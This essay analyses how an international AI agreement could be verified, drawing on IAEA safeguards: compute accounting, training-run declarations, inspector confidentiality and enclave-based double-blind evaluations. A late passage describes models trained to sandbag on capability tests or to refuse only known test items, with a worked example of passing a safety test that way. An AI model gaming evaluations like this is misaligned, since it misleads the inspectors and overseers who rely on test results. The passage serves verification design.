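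The United States makes the plainest sovereignty objection. In November, VOA reported, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" AI. By rejecting international control for itself while licensing other countries' access to chips, the United States gives those countries an easy argument, whatever the merits of the licences.

### What the remedies would cost the leading states

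The leading states have a practical reason to offer other states something, because they cannot trace chips abroad without help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An inspectorate could use such records, but it would depend on Malaysia to collect them.

The simplest remedy is to apply the same threshold and the same inspections to everyone. This would be a large concession for the United States and China, which could no longer choose which sites to offer and would have to admit inspectors to data centres that their armed forces or intelligence agencies use. The agreement might still seem unfair if it banned training above the threshold, because companies that had already crossed it would keep their models while everyone else had to stay below it. Brazil could then make the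 same complaint it makes about nuclear weapons. A duty to declare large training runs would avoid this problem because it would still let others catch up.

Regional inspectorates would make inspections feel less foreign. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand could inspect one another's data centres, much as Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants through their joint agency, ABACC. The United States would have to give up some of its licensing power in return, and would worry that all four states profit from Chinese customers and might inspect leniently. A second inspection by an international body would help, as it does in South America, but someone would have to pay for both inspections. ABACC also worked because Brazil and Argentina were rivals with similar programmes, and each wanted to see inside the other's. In AI, that describes the United States and China better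 than it describes most regions.

Recruiting inspectors from many countries is easier. The IAEA already does this, and states can refuse individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several experienced Europeans. The leading AI states would have to admit people whose governments want the technology they are inspecting. The risk of leaks is fairly small when inspectors count chips but considerable when they test unreleased models, and most specialists in that testing live in the leading states anyway. A mixed staff may reduce suspicion of bias, but it would not make states' duties more equal.

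Sharing benefits would answer what India and the African governments have asked for. A common pool of 10,000 advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost the leading states $300 million, plus buildings and electricity, which rich countries could easily afford. The political concessions would be harder to make. After the suspension in June, other governments would want a guarantee that no single supplier could cut them off, so the United States would have to give up a means of pressure that it values. It would also have to prevent misuse. Supplying computing time and access to models would be safer than handing over chips or model weights, but would leave the recipients dependent on whoever ran the computers.

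Giving states outside the frontier a vote in the governing body would be the largest concession for the leading states. On the IAEA's Board, 13 seats go to members with advanced nuclear technology and 22 to members elected with regional balance. Each member has one vote and none has a veto, so the United States usually wins by finding allies. It and three European governments carried the June 2026 resolution on Iran this way, against Russia, China and Niger, as JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026) reports. In an AI body of the same size, the United States and China would together have two votes out of 35, and the other members could set a threshold that neither wanted.

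Neither government seems likely to accept that. They might accept a rule that major decisions need both a majority of all members and a majority of the states with the most compute. If only two states were in that second group, each would have a veto. The other members could block a threshold they thought unfair but could not impose one. Brazil would still have more influence than it has over the November rule, on which it can send comments.

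## Can declarations of training runs be shown to be complete?

Under an AI agreement, developers would have to declare training runs above a threshold, and the other members would want to know whether any were missing. Iraq passed its inspections before 1991 because everything it had declared was there, even though its declaration was incomplete. The IAEA's best example of checking completeness comes from South Africa, where inspectors reconstructed fifteen years of a plant's production from its records. An AI inspectorate could try something similar with the hours that chips are in use.

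### What a declaration would contain

A useful declaration would give at least the site of the run, the chips, the dates, the number of operations, the purpose, and the resulting model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, also mentions safety tests, evaluation results, and how people later use the system. Many developers already have to estimate the number of operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists laws and bills, in the European Union and several American states, that tie duties to a model's compute or development cost.

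States give the IAEA comparable information in two kinds of document. Design information describes a plant, and inventory reports describe the material in it.

| Entry for a training run | Nearest nuclear equivalent | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Design information: location and layout | Visit the building |
| Chips | Design information: equipment and capacity | Check a sample of serial numbers |
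| Dates | Inventory reports: dates of receipts and shipments | Compare logs with electricity records |
| Operations | Inventory reports: amounts of material | Add up chip-hours and re-run samples |
| Purpose | Design information: what the plant is for | Read the code and data, then make a judgement |
| Resulting model | Inventory reports: the product in store | Compare the file with a hash the developer has already handed over |

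The site and the chips have close nuclear counterparts. The number of operations is harder to check than an amount of uranium. South Africa's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regulations, 2023* (2023) require anyone holding nuclear material to take stock within 30 days of the end of each year and resolve any discrepancy with the books. Nobody can do the same for last year's chip-hours (one chip for one hour), because a chip looks the same afterwards whether it trained a model, answered customers or did nothing. The inspector has to rely on records made at the time, the electricity bill and the models produced.

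The purpose of a training run is the weakest entry in a declaration, because the same chips and much of the same code can serve many purposes. South Africa also left the purpose out of its nuclear declaration.

### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991, and the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its members, asked the Director General to verify that the country's inventory was complete. Weighing the enriched uranium in the vault could not show whether there was more elsewhere, so inspectors had to work out how much the country's enrichment plants had made in total.

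They began with the uranium-235 balance. The uranium-235 entering a plant should equal the amount leaving in the enriched product plus the amount left in the depleted waste. But nearly all the material was in the waste, which the managers considered almost worthless and had not measured carefully. If the uranium-235 share of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium is uncertain by 0.05 percentage points, the amount of uranium-235 is uncertain by 50 kg, or two significant quantities. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an apparent discrepancy in the balance for the pilot plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium. Either poor accounts or missing uranium could have caused it.

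The inspectors therefore looked at how the plant had run. South Africa first offered its operating records, which the inspectors considered insufficient. It then added the accounts, electricity consumption from 1980 onwards, the history of its uranium imports, and its own figures for unaccounted material. The inspectors checked records at random for consistency and studied the periods when output had fluctuated. Secret production would have had to show up in the records, for example as extra electricity use or as operating hours without any product. The records agreed with each other and with the declared output. South Africa withheld only the shipping documents for some imports, to protect its suppliers.

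Safeguards agreements require states to keep such records for only five years. South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s, and the inspectors were lucky that nobody had thrown them away. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, former inspectors recall taking small samples of the documents to check whether they were genuine. Agencies in several countries, including the FBI, dated the samples and got the same results.

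One inspector spent much of his time recreating the plant's operations with a hand calculator. He estimated how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had produced before he learned how much it had declared, so he could not adjust his figure to match. He also depended on the people who had run the plant, because its unusual process caused chemical losses that no outsider could have predicted. He told PNNL that without their cooperation "we would've had no chance".

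The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) notes that operating problems kept the plant's output of weapon-grade uranium below expectations. An analyst who knew only the plant's design would have overestimated its output and might have accused South Africa of hiding uranium that never existed.

By September 1993 inspectors had made 22 trips and examined many thousands of records. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk to a size that ordinary uncertainty could explain, and the plant's estimated capacity also fitted the declaration. A discrepancy at a second plant, which made low enriched uranium, was still unresolved. The IAEA had "found no evidence" that anything was missing and considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's figures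 were consistent, but it did not say that the inventory was complete.

In March 1993, six months after the first report, South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons. It had built six and part of a seventh, and dismantled them before the safeguards agreement took effect. The IAEA's conclusion about the inventory still held, because the uranium from the bombs was in the declared stock. But inspectors had worked in the country for sixteen months without being told what the uranium had been for. One of them later said that there was far too much of it for South Africa's research reactor, and that the team would have had to raise this if the government had not disclosed the weapons first.

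South Africa had given up its programme and wanted other countries to believe it. North Korea, asked similar questions in the same year, refused a second visit to one building. Inspectors are therefore most likely to get records and help from staff in the countries where they have the least to find. The method is still valuable, because an honest state with faulty accounts would otherwise have no way to dispel the suspicions they cause.

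An AI agreement could copy two parts of this fairly easily. It should require developers to keep their logs for much longer than five years, or at least until inspectors have finished reviewing the period. Digital logs have no ink that a laboratory can date, so developers should also hand over cryptographic commitments to the logs while the work is going on.

Keeping everything may be harder. South Africa had destroyed most of its classified weapons documents by the day before the announcement. Inspectors recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months, because it could have helped someone build a bomb. Saved copies of a dangerous model would also be risky to keep.

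### Balancing chip-hours

The equivalent of the uranium-235 balance for a data centre is

chip-hours available = chip-hours declared + idle chip-hours.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the owner declares 6.5 million, 700,000 chip-hours, or 9.7%, are unaccounted for. At the H100 rate used earlier, that is enough for about 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the European threshold but equals the strictest limit anyone has proposed for a training run.

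The owner might explain most of the gap as follows:

| Explanation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 300 chips kept as spares all month | 216,000 |
| 4,000 chips switched off for two days of repairs | 192,000 |
| 500 new chips that started work on day 11 | 120,000 |
| Jobs that crashed before the software logged them | 60,000 |
| No explanation | 112,000 |

An inspector could check the first three explanations against purchase and maintenance records, but would need the operators' help to check the crashed jobs. The remaining 112,000 chip-hours would allow about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, a sixtieth of the European threshold. A single gap of that size is too small to worry about, but it would matter if it recurred every month or appeared at a hundred data centres.

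Electricity records would help, as they did in South Africa. This example assumes that a chip draws 700 watts when working and 100 watts when idle. If the 700,000 undeclared hours really were idle, the chips would use 4,620 megawatt-hours in the month. If the chips were secretly working during those hours, they would use 5,040, about 9% more. A meter can easily measure that difference, but the inspector also has to know how much power the declared work needs. A 5% error in that estimate would account for more than half of the difference.

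The owner can also close the gap by exaggerating, for example by declaring 1.7 million chip-hours for a run that took one million. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper on agreements between rival states, discusses how to check such declarations. The online version predicts that checking totals alone, such as a model's training operations or the split between training and other uses, will not be sufficient. Someone also has to check whether the declared work took place.

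### Re-running samples of a run

As in the neutral data centre, an inspector can re-run the training between two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. The computation this takes depends on how often the developer saves them.

A 30-day run on 10,000 chips that saves a checkpoint every hour has 720 segments of 10,000 chip-hours each. The developer commits to all the checkpoints before the inspector chooses 29 segments at random. If a tenth of the segments are false, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Repeating the 29 segments takes 290,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the original run.

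Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for the check. With a checkpoint every minute, each segment takes about 167 chip-hours. The inspector could repeat 299 of them for about 50,000 chip-hours, or 0.7% of the run, and have a 95% chance of catching a developer who had falsified 1% of the segments. But the developer would have to store 43,200 checkpoints instead of 720. At a terabyte each, that is 43 petabytes, so the two sides would probably settle on an interval between a minute and an hour.

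A segment fails the check if the computation does not produce the next checkpoint, which means the developer used different code or data from what it declared. It also fails if the computation reaches that checkpoint with much less work than declared, which means the developer overstated the hours. In the example of the exaggerated run, each segment would need 41% less computation than declared, so one sample would be enough to flag the discrepancy. An exaggeration of 3% could pass as an ordinary difference in efficiency.

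Honest repetitions of a training run also differ slightly, because computers round numbers and different types of chip do so at different points. These differences grow over millions of steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes calculating with more digits than the training needs and then rounding, so that both computers usually arrive at the same number. The trainer also records which way it rounded the borderline cases. Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the repetition, but *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* lists thirteen open problems that researchers would have to solve first.

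Re-running a declared training run can confirm that it happened as described, which prevents an owner from overstating the chip-hours it used. The inspector still needs the chip-hour balance to detect undeclared runs, and that balance becomes much more informative once re-running has confirmed its entries.

### What counts as one run

All this assumes that a training run has a beginning, an end and a single product. That described language model training reasonably well a few years ago, but it fits current practice less well.

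In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts. This is inference, or using a model to produce output, and chips do much the same work when the model responds to customers. If the model used the internet during an attempt, an inspector may be unable to repeat that attempt because the websites have changed.

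Ordinary inference can also contribute to training, because a developer may save a model's answers to customers and train the next model on them. If the declaration leaves out the chip-hours that produced those answers, a developer could do a large part of the work for a new model without declaring it. But a rule that includes them might require the developer to declare chip-hours months after they were used, when it decides to train on the data.

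A threshold also works poorly if it applies to each run separately. Five runs of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, each continuing from the model the last one produced, add up to 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, though no single run is. The Act deals with this by counting the cumulative computation used to train a model. An international declaration should do the same, and should name the earlier model each run started from, so that inspectors can add up the whole chain.

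Training spread over several sites raises a similar problem. Each data centre may do only a modest amount of the work, so the declaration has to cover the model as a whole, and inspectors have to compare records from all the sites. Data passing between the sites might also go somewhere nobody monitors. A reader of the *System overview* suggested that sites could take part in a joint run if the hash of everything leaving one matched the hash of what arrived at another. This could work between monitored sites, but every site in the run would need the equipment.

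### Dean and Larsen's accounts of compute by use

Developers could be required to account for all their compute, which would avoid the need to define a training run. Dean and Larsen propose this for AI companies in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026). They work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants the companies to slow down.

Each company would log every job on its chips with the type of chip, the time, and who or what started it. For research, the log would also point to the code and data. For inference, it would give the model, the amount of text processed, and a transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. The company would convert the hours of different chips into a common unit and estimate how long its chips sat idle. It would then sort the jobs, partly by hand and partly with AI, by whether they help make AI more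 capable.

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies its auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. An outside auditor would verify the report.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company before and after it agrees to slow down:

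| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This handles reinforcement learning and chains of runs much better than a list of training runs does, because every chip-hour must be accounted for. It also covers the many small experiments developers use to improve their methods. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that these experiments matter as much as the big runs. If an agreement delayed only the big runs, developers would keep finding better methods in the meantime and could make a sudden leap once they were allowed to train again.

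The drawback is that somebody has to classify the work, which requires more judgement than counting operations. Dean and Larsen admit that research that improves capabilities is hard to define precisely and that many cases are borderline. For example, two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research or product development.

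Dean and Larsen consider their basic method not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Executives might lie, and employees might run a project that their leadership does not know about. A company could also technically comply with the rules by describing research generously or by having some of it done on computers that the accounts don't cover. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, which should at least make chief executives check the figures before signing them.

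They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. This is a forecast, and in the copy on the group's blog they write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". The estimate still raises the question of whether 6% would be good enough.

An error of 6 percentage points might be tolerable for their own purpose. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for improving capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year what they call the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. With an error that large, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, which would weaken the slowdown but not make it pointless.

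For a limit on training runs, the answer depends on how many chips the developer has. The next table takes 6% of all the chips and assumes that they run at the H100 rate for 90 days:

| Chips | 6% of them | Operations in 90 days | Compared with the European threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | About a fifth |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Almost twice |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Almost 19 times |

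A developer with a million chips could therefore hide a run far above the European threshold within the margin of error, but could not hide a run of 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit in the proposals compared earlier. Nuclear accountants have the same difficulty with large reprocessing plants. Strict thresholds will need better accounts than Dean and Larsen promise, at least for the largest developers.

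### A trial at a working data centre

Lifland distinguishes checking that the compute an auditor can see is used as claimed from checking that no compute is hidden elsewhere. The *System overview* deals with the first. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of an earlier draft, its author agrees that undeclared data centres are a very important problem but leaves them out of scope, as more a political matter than a technical one. An inspectorate would need the chip register and intelligence to find them.

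An adversarial trial could settle much of the first question. A developer would lend a working data centre for six months, with its normal mixture of research, customer work and breakdowns. In 13 of the 26 weeks, chosen at random, a team with the same access as the company's own engineers would try to hide a training run. Without knowing which weeks these were, the auditors would have to say for each week whether anything was missing from the declaration and, if so, how large it was.

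The weeks without a hidden run would be just as important, because they would show how often the auditors accuse an honest operator. The hidden runs should vary in size, so that the trial shows the smallest one the auditors can reliably find. Some should be spread over several weeks or disguised as inference, because the definition of a run is least clear in those cases.

A six-month trial would give only a rough estimate. If the auditors found all 13 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident only of catching at least about four in five similar runs. But even a rough estimate would be better evidence than the 6%, and a failure would show engineers what to fix. The attackers should come from outside the company and have a strong incentive to win, such as a large bonus for every run the auditors miss.

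## Can inspectors examine a model without learning its secrets?

To check a training run, inspectors need the developer's logs, its code and saved copies of its model. Developers wouldn't willingly show these to a competitor, and governments wouldn't want a rival's experts to take them home. The IAEA has faced a similar worry since its first inspections, so an AI inspectorate could reasonably start from the IAEA's rules.

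### The IAEA's rules on confidentiality

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text for comprehensive agreements, requires the Agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Inspectors may ask only for the information they need. The Agency may share what they learn with its Board and with staff who need it, and it may publish summaries only if the states concerned agree. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can ask inspectors to study the drawings on its premises instead of taking them away.

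If a state refuses an inspector, the Agency has to propose somebody else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Board can take it up. Grossi said Iran's refusals in 2023 had removed about a third of the core group of inspectors working there. Few people can test a leading AI model properly, so an AI treaty should probably limit how many inspectors a state may refuse.

The Additional Protocol allows managed access, inspection under agreed limits such as covers over equipment irrelevant to the question. It also requires strict internal rules on secrecy, which the Board endorsed in 1997. Under these rules a state can have a document classified as "safeguards confidential", and the IAEA may not declassify it without that state's consent. Employees remain bound to secrecy after they leave. In a letter that appears in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent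 Mission* (2021), Iran listed all these provisions to argue that the Agency was not following them.

Confidentiality can also make disputes easier to settle. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the collapse of the INF Treaty that governments should raise doubts about compliance early and, where possible, in private, because public accusations make positions harder to change.

### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

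The worst known abuse of an international inspectorate involved the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in Iraq in the 1990s. UNSCOM dealt with Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear program. UNSCOM borrowed many of its specialists and much of its equipment from governments, especially the United States.

Iraqi officials were hiding weapons documents and moving them ahead of inspections, so UNSCOM's inspectors carried radio scanners to overhear the officials' conversations. UNSCOM's leaders approved this. The eavesdropping served the inspections, though Iraq called it spying.

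In early 1999 American newspapers reported that, in a separate operation, US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. The equipment reportedly intercepted Iraqi military communications for about three years without UNSCOM's leaders knowing. Unnamed American officials confirmed that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams.

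The US government publicly replied that it had helped UNSCOM get past Iraqi concealment and had not used it to undermine the regime. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied letting any government use the inspections for its own purposes. His denial could have been honest, since the newspapers described an operation that nobody had told him about.

Two further claims are less certain. Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, alleges that the CIA used inspections to help coup plotters in 1996. Some analysts believe that information from the inspections helped the United States and Britain choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. The targets included buildings of Saddam Hussein's security services, which inspectors had studied closely, but satellites and defectors could have supplied the same locations.

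UNSCOM's inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees, not officials on loan from governments. This closed the most obvious channel for spying, although an intelligence agency can still recruit a UN employee. An AI inspectorate should therefore limit what any one inspector sees, however carefully it chooses its staff.

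### Iran's accusations about leaks

Some of Iran's complaints are easy to confirm. The IAEA's restricted reports regularly reach journalists before the Board meets, and news agencies quote them within hours. Iran protested this in 2005 and again in its 2021 letter, where it said more than 1,000 people could open the reports on the Agency's website for member states.

Details in such reports could help an attacker. According to IAEA reports, the centrifuges at Natanz ran in groups of 164. Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged centrifuges there around 2010, searched for groups of that size. But its creators also knew which control equipment Iran used and how Iran had set it up. They could not have learned this from the reports, so they must have had a better source.

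A much more serious accusation came in June 2025, when Iranian state media published what they said were papers from a captured Israeli archive. According to the papers, the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel later assassinated. No independent party has authenticated them. Iran was now asking others to believe papers whose origin they could not check, as the governments that accused it using the laptop documents had done.

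Israel could also have found some of the names without a leak. In 2007 the Security Council published a sanctions list that named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Iran accuses Israel of killing in 2020, and mentioned that the IAEA had asked to interview him. Israel's knowledge of a name is therefore weak evidence that somebody at the IAEA supplied it, though Iran's claim could still be true. Iran could also reasonably resent the interview request, because it had helped draw attention to Fakhrizadeh.

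Grossi maintains that the IAEA is impartial. He also said that month that the Agency had established that Iran had held some confidential IAEA documents for years, which, if he is right, means Iran had been spying on the inspectors too.

Iran raised the issue of IAEA confidentiality again on 8 September 2026, the day before the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), published by the Iranian state news agency IRNA, reported the claim that earlier breaches had exposed information that saboteurs later used against safeguarded facilities. Sabotage of Iranian facilities certainly happened, but the link to a breach at the IAEA remains an allegation.

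In 2021 Iran asked the IAEA to leave detailed results out of its reports and to publish nothing about Iran without Iran's consent. This would have reduced the damage from leaks, but Board members would have had to rely on the Director General's word when they voted. Iran's better proposal, in the same letter, was a commission to settle confidentiality disputes, like the one at the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. An AI agreement should have such a commission from the start, because a developer that suspects a leak could otherwise complain only to the inspectorate it suspects.

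### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was about to start an enrichment plant at Resende. It said the navy's centrifuges were more efficient than foreign ones, and put up screens so that inspectors could not see them. Some critics suspected that Brazil was really hiding how much of the design it had copied.

The IAEA could find out where the uranium went without seeing how the machines worked. Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 0.711% uranium-235, and separates it into fuel at 4% and waste at 0.3%. It must then produce about 111 kg of fuel and 889 kg of waste. Inspectors can weigh the containers entering and leaving the plant and analyse samples, and they will notice if a substantial amount of fuel is missing.

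The weak point is that the operator could use secret pipes to feed in undeclared uranium and draw off the product, and the declared amounts would still balance. Under the compromise that Brazil and the IAEA reached that autumn, Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but made the screens smaller, so that inspectors could see the pipes and valves leading to and from the centrifuges. Particles on surfaces, like those found in Iran, could also reveal undeclared enrichment.

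Both sides got most of what they wanted. Brazil protected its design, and inspectors could follow the uranium. An AI inspector could similarly test what a model does without learning how the developer built it. But the amounts at Resende have to balance because uranium atoms do not disappear, while no comparable law connects a model's test answers to everything else it might be able to do.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

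Inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads have a harder problem, because they need to know that an object is a real warhead but its owner cannot let them see the design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the object's radiation, compares the result with agreed limits, and shows inspectors only a green or a red light. However, the owner may fear that the device secretly records the measurement, and the inspectors may fear that it shows green for any object.

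In 2014 physicists at Princeton University and their colleagues proposed a way to compare a warhead with a reference warhead using detectors without electronics. Both warheads are hidden in boxes. A source sends neutrons through each box into detectors on the far side, where some neutrons leave countable bubbles. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with just enough bubbles that a genuine warhead will bring the total to a number both sides know.

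Suppose this figure is 1,000 and a genuine warhead adds 600 bubbles at one detector. The owner loads 400 in advance, so the inspector counts about 1,000 without learning how many the test added. If the owner presents a fake that lets more neutrons through and adds 700, the inspector counts about 1,100. A count of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32 (its square root), so the fake's count is more than three standard deviations too high at this detector alone, and there are many detectors.

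The owner might cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the fake, so the inspector picks at random, after the loading, which set goes behind which box. A set loaded for the fake will give a wrong total behind the genuine warhead, so the owner escapes detection only half the time. Over five rounds, the chance of escaping every time is one in 32.

The Princeton group tested the principle in 2016 on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium. The detectors showed whether two arrangements of cubes matched without revealing either arrangement. Nobody has used the method on a real warhead under a treaty. It can only prove that two objects are the same, so a fake would pass if the reference were an identical fake. To guard against this, the inspector would have to choose the reference at random, for example from missiles already on duty.

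Proving that two AI models are the same is much easier. An inspector can compare the hashes of the two files, and so confirm in September that a developer is still using the model inspected in June. Inspectors can't determine whether the model is dangerous this way, because there is no reference model to compare it with. But the basic idea of an information barrier still applies, because the two sides can agree on a question and let the inspector receive only the answer.

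Limiting answers to yes or no also limits what a dishonest inspector could take away. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten thousand answers carry at most 10,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. An inspector could not smuggle out the model this way, but if the questions were well chosen, the answers would reveal a good deal about what the model can do.

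### What a model inspection would expose

An inspector might want four kinds of access:

| Access | What it helps to establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | How the model behaves in use | Its abilities, and enough answers to help a rival train an imitation |
| Weights | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that its ordinary answers hide | The model itself |
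| Training data | Whether the developer trained it on dangerous material | Sources, private or licensed data, and part of the recipe |
| Code | Whether the developer trained it as declared | Methods that could save a rival a great deal of computation |

Developers usually let outside testers only ask a model questions, as Harack notes. This shows whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent when asked. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse, a refusal does not show that it lacks the information. An inspector with access to the weights could examine the model's internal activity, or train it a little further to see whether the refusals disappear.

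Weights are also what developers guard most closely. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives two reasons: the most advanced commercial models at the time cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a stolen model could threaten national security or help criminals. An inspectorate should therefore follow the IAEA's rule of asking for the minimum, and request weights only when questions cannot settle the matter.

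### A trial with stand-ins

OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic held their joint demonstration in 2024. They used a secure enclave, the part of a computer that confidential computing hides even from the computer's owner.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial that used GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, in place of a secret Anthropic model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of a secret government test. Each organisation kept its own material on its own computers and supplied a mock version, which a researcher used to write the test program. Both organisations read and approved the program before GPT-2 and the questions were sent, encrypted, to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher, and shut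 down.

Both organisations could therefore see the program, the conditions for using it, and a log of everyone's actions. The researcher also saw the result and the model's complete architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which a developer would normally want to hide. The procedure was not designed to show either side the other's real material.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. The computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. A treaty inspectorate would presumably need much longer to get two rival governments to approve a program.

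The trial showed that two organisations could go through the steps together. It did not show that the enclave would protect a valuable secret, because the model and the questions were public and nobody tried to steal them. It also did not show that the method works for a large model running on many chips at once, where the timing of messages between the chips could leak information. OpenMined later wrote in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had not reached the central milestone of protecting real secrets on both sides.

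### A test with real secrets

OpenMined and Google announced on 27 August 2026 that they had reached it with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

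*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also covers cases where the code itself is secret. Each side would normally read all the code before approving it, but here the owner can black out parts of it. Software then checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other side does not learn what the hidden code does, but it knows that its prompts cannot leak through that code.

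Google did not do this for all of its code, because replacing its proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted that some code stayed uninspected. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. AVERI relied on Google's own services to sign and check the report of what software was running, so Google, which supplied the model and the cloud, also supplied part of the evidence that the cloud was keeping AVERI's prompts from Google.

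This is good enough for organisations that broadly trust each other, and much better than sending the prompts to Google in plain text. It would not be good enough for China to test an American model. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them. In the Google test both were American companies, and a Chinese inspector would assume that Washington could order them to cooperate. A neutral data centre would remove the worry about the provider but not about the manufacturer.

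The test also ran on a single H100 chip, while the most capable models need many. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters as the next step. They found that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort, and that the chips' performance was no longer the main obstacle.

### Why the tests must stay secret too

The developer in these trials was not allowed to see the questions, because a developer that knows them can change the model. A state under nuclear safeguards knows roughly how the IAEA will analyse a sample, but this knowledge does not change the uranium.

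*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this with a student seeing an exam in advance. It can happen by accident when test questions end up in the text that developers collect for training. Xu and colleagues, whom the Google and OpenMined team cite, found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models they examined in 2024. A developer can also distort the results on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could train a model to do worse than it can on particular tests of ability, or to behave safely only on particular tests of safety.

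Suppose a test has 200 dangerous requests, and a model passes if it complies with at most 15% of them. Without special training, the model would comply with 40, or 20%. But the developer has obtained 100 of the requests and trained the model to refuse just those. It now complies with none of those 100 and 20 of the rest, which is 10% overall, so it passes.

An inspector who kept the two halves separate would see the trick at once. It would therefore help to mix questions from earlier inspections with new ones and compare the results. If a model does far better on the old questions, the developer has probably trained on them, whether or not it meant to. New questions are expensive to write, so inspectors will be tempted to reuse old ones, and an enclave makes that less risky.

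Some test questions are also dangerous to share. Harack points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may have to contain such knowledge. A government might then refuse to send its best test to a foreign developer for the same reason the developer refuses to send out its weights.

A developer that fails a secret test cannot tell whether the questions were fair. The inspectorate could at least publish a cryptographic hash of the questions before the test, so that it could later show it had not changed them. It could also let experts from a third country read the questions, and release the harmless ones to the developer after retiring them.

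### What a leak would hand over

Most leaks from nuclear inspections reveal information about a capability rather than the capability itself. A government that obtained drawings of Brazil's centrifuges would still need years to build a plant. A government that learned the location of a laboratory could bomb it, possibly killing people, but would not gain one of its own.

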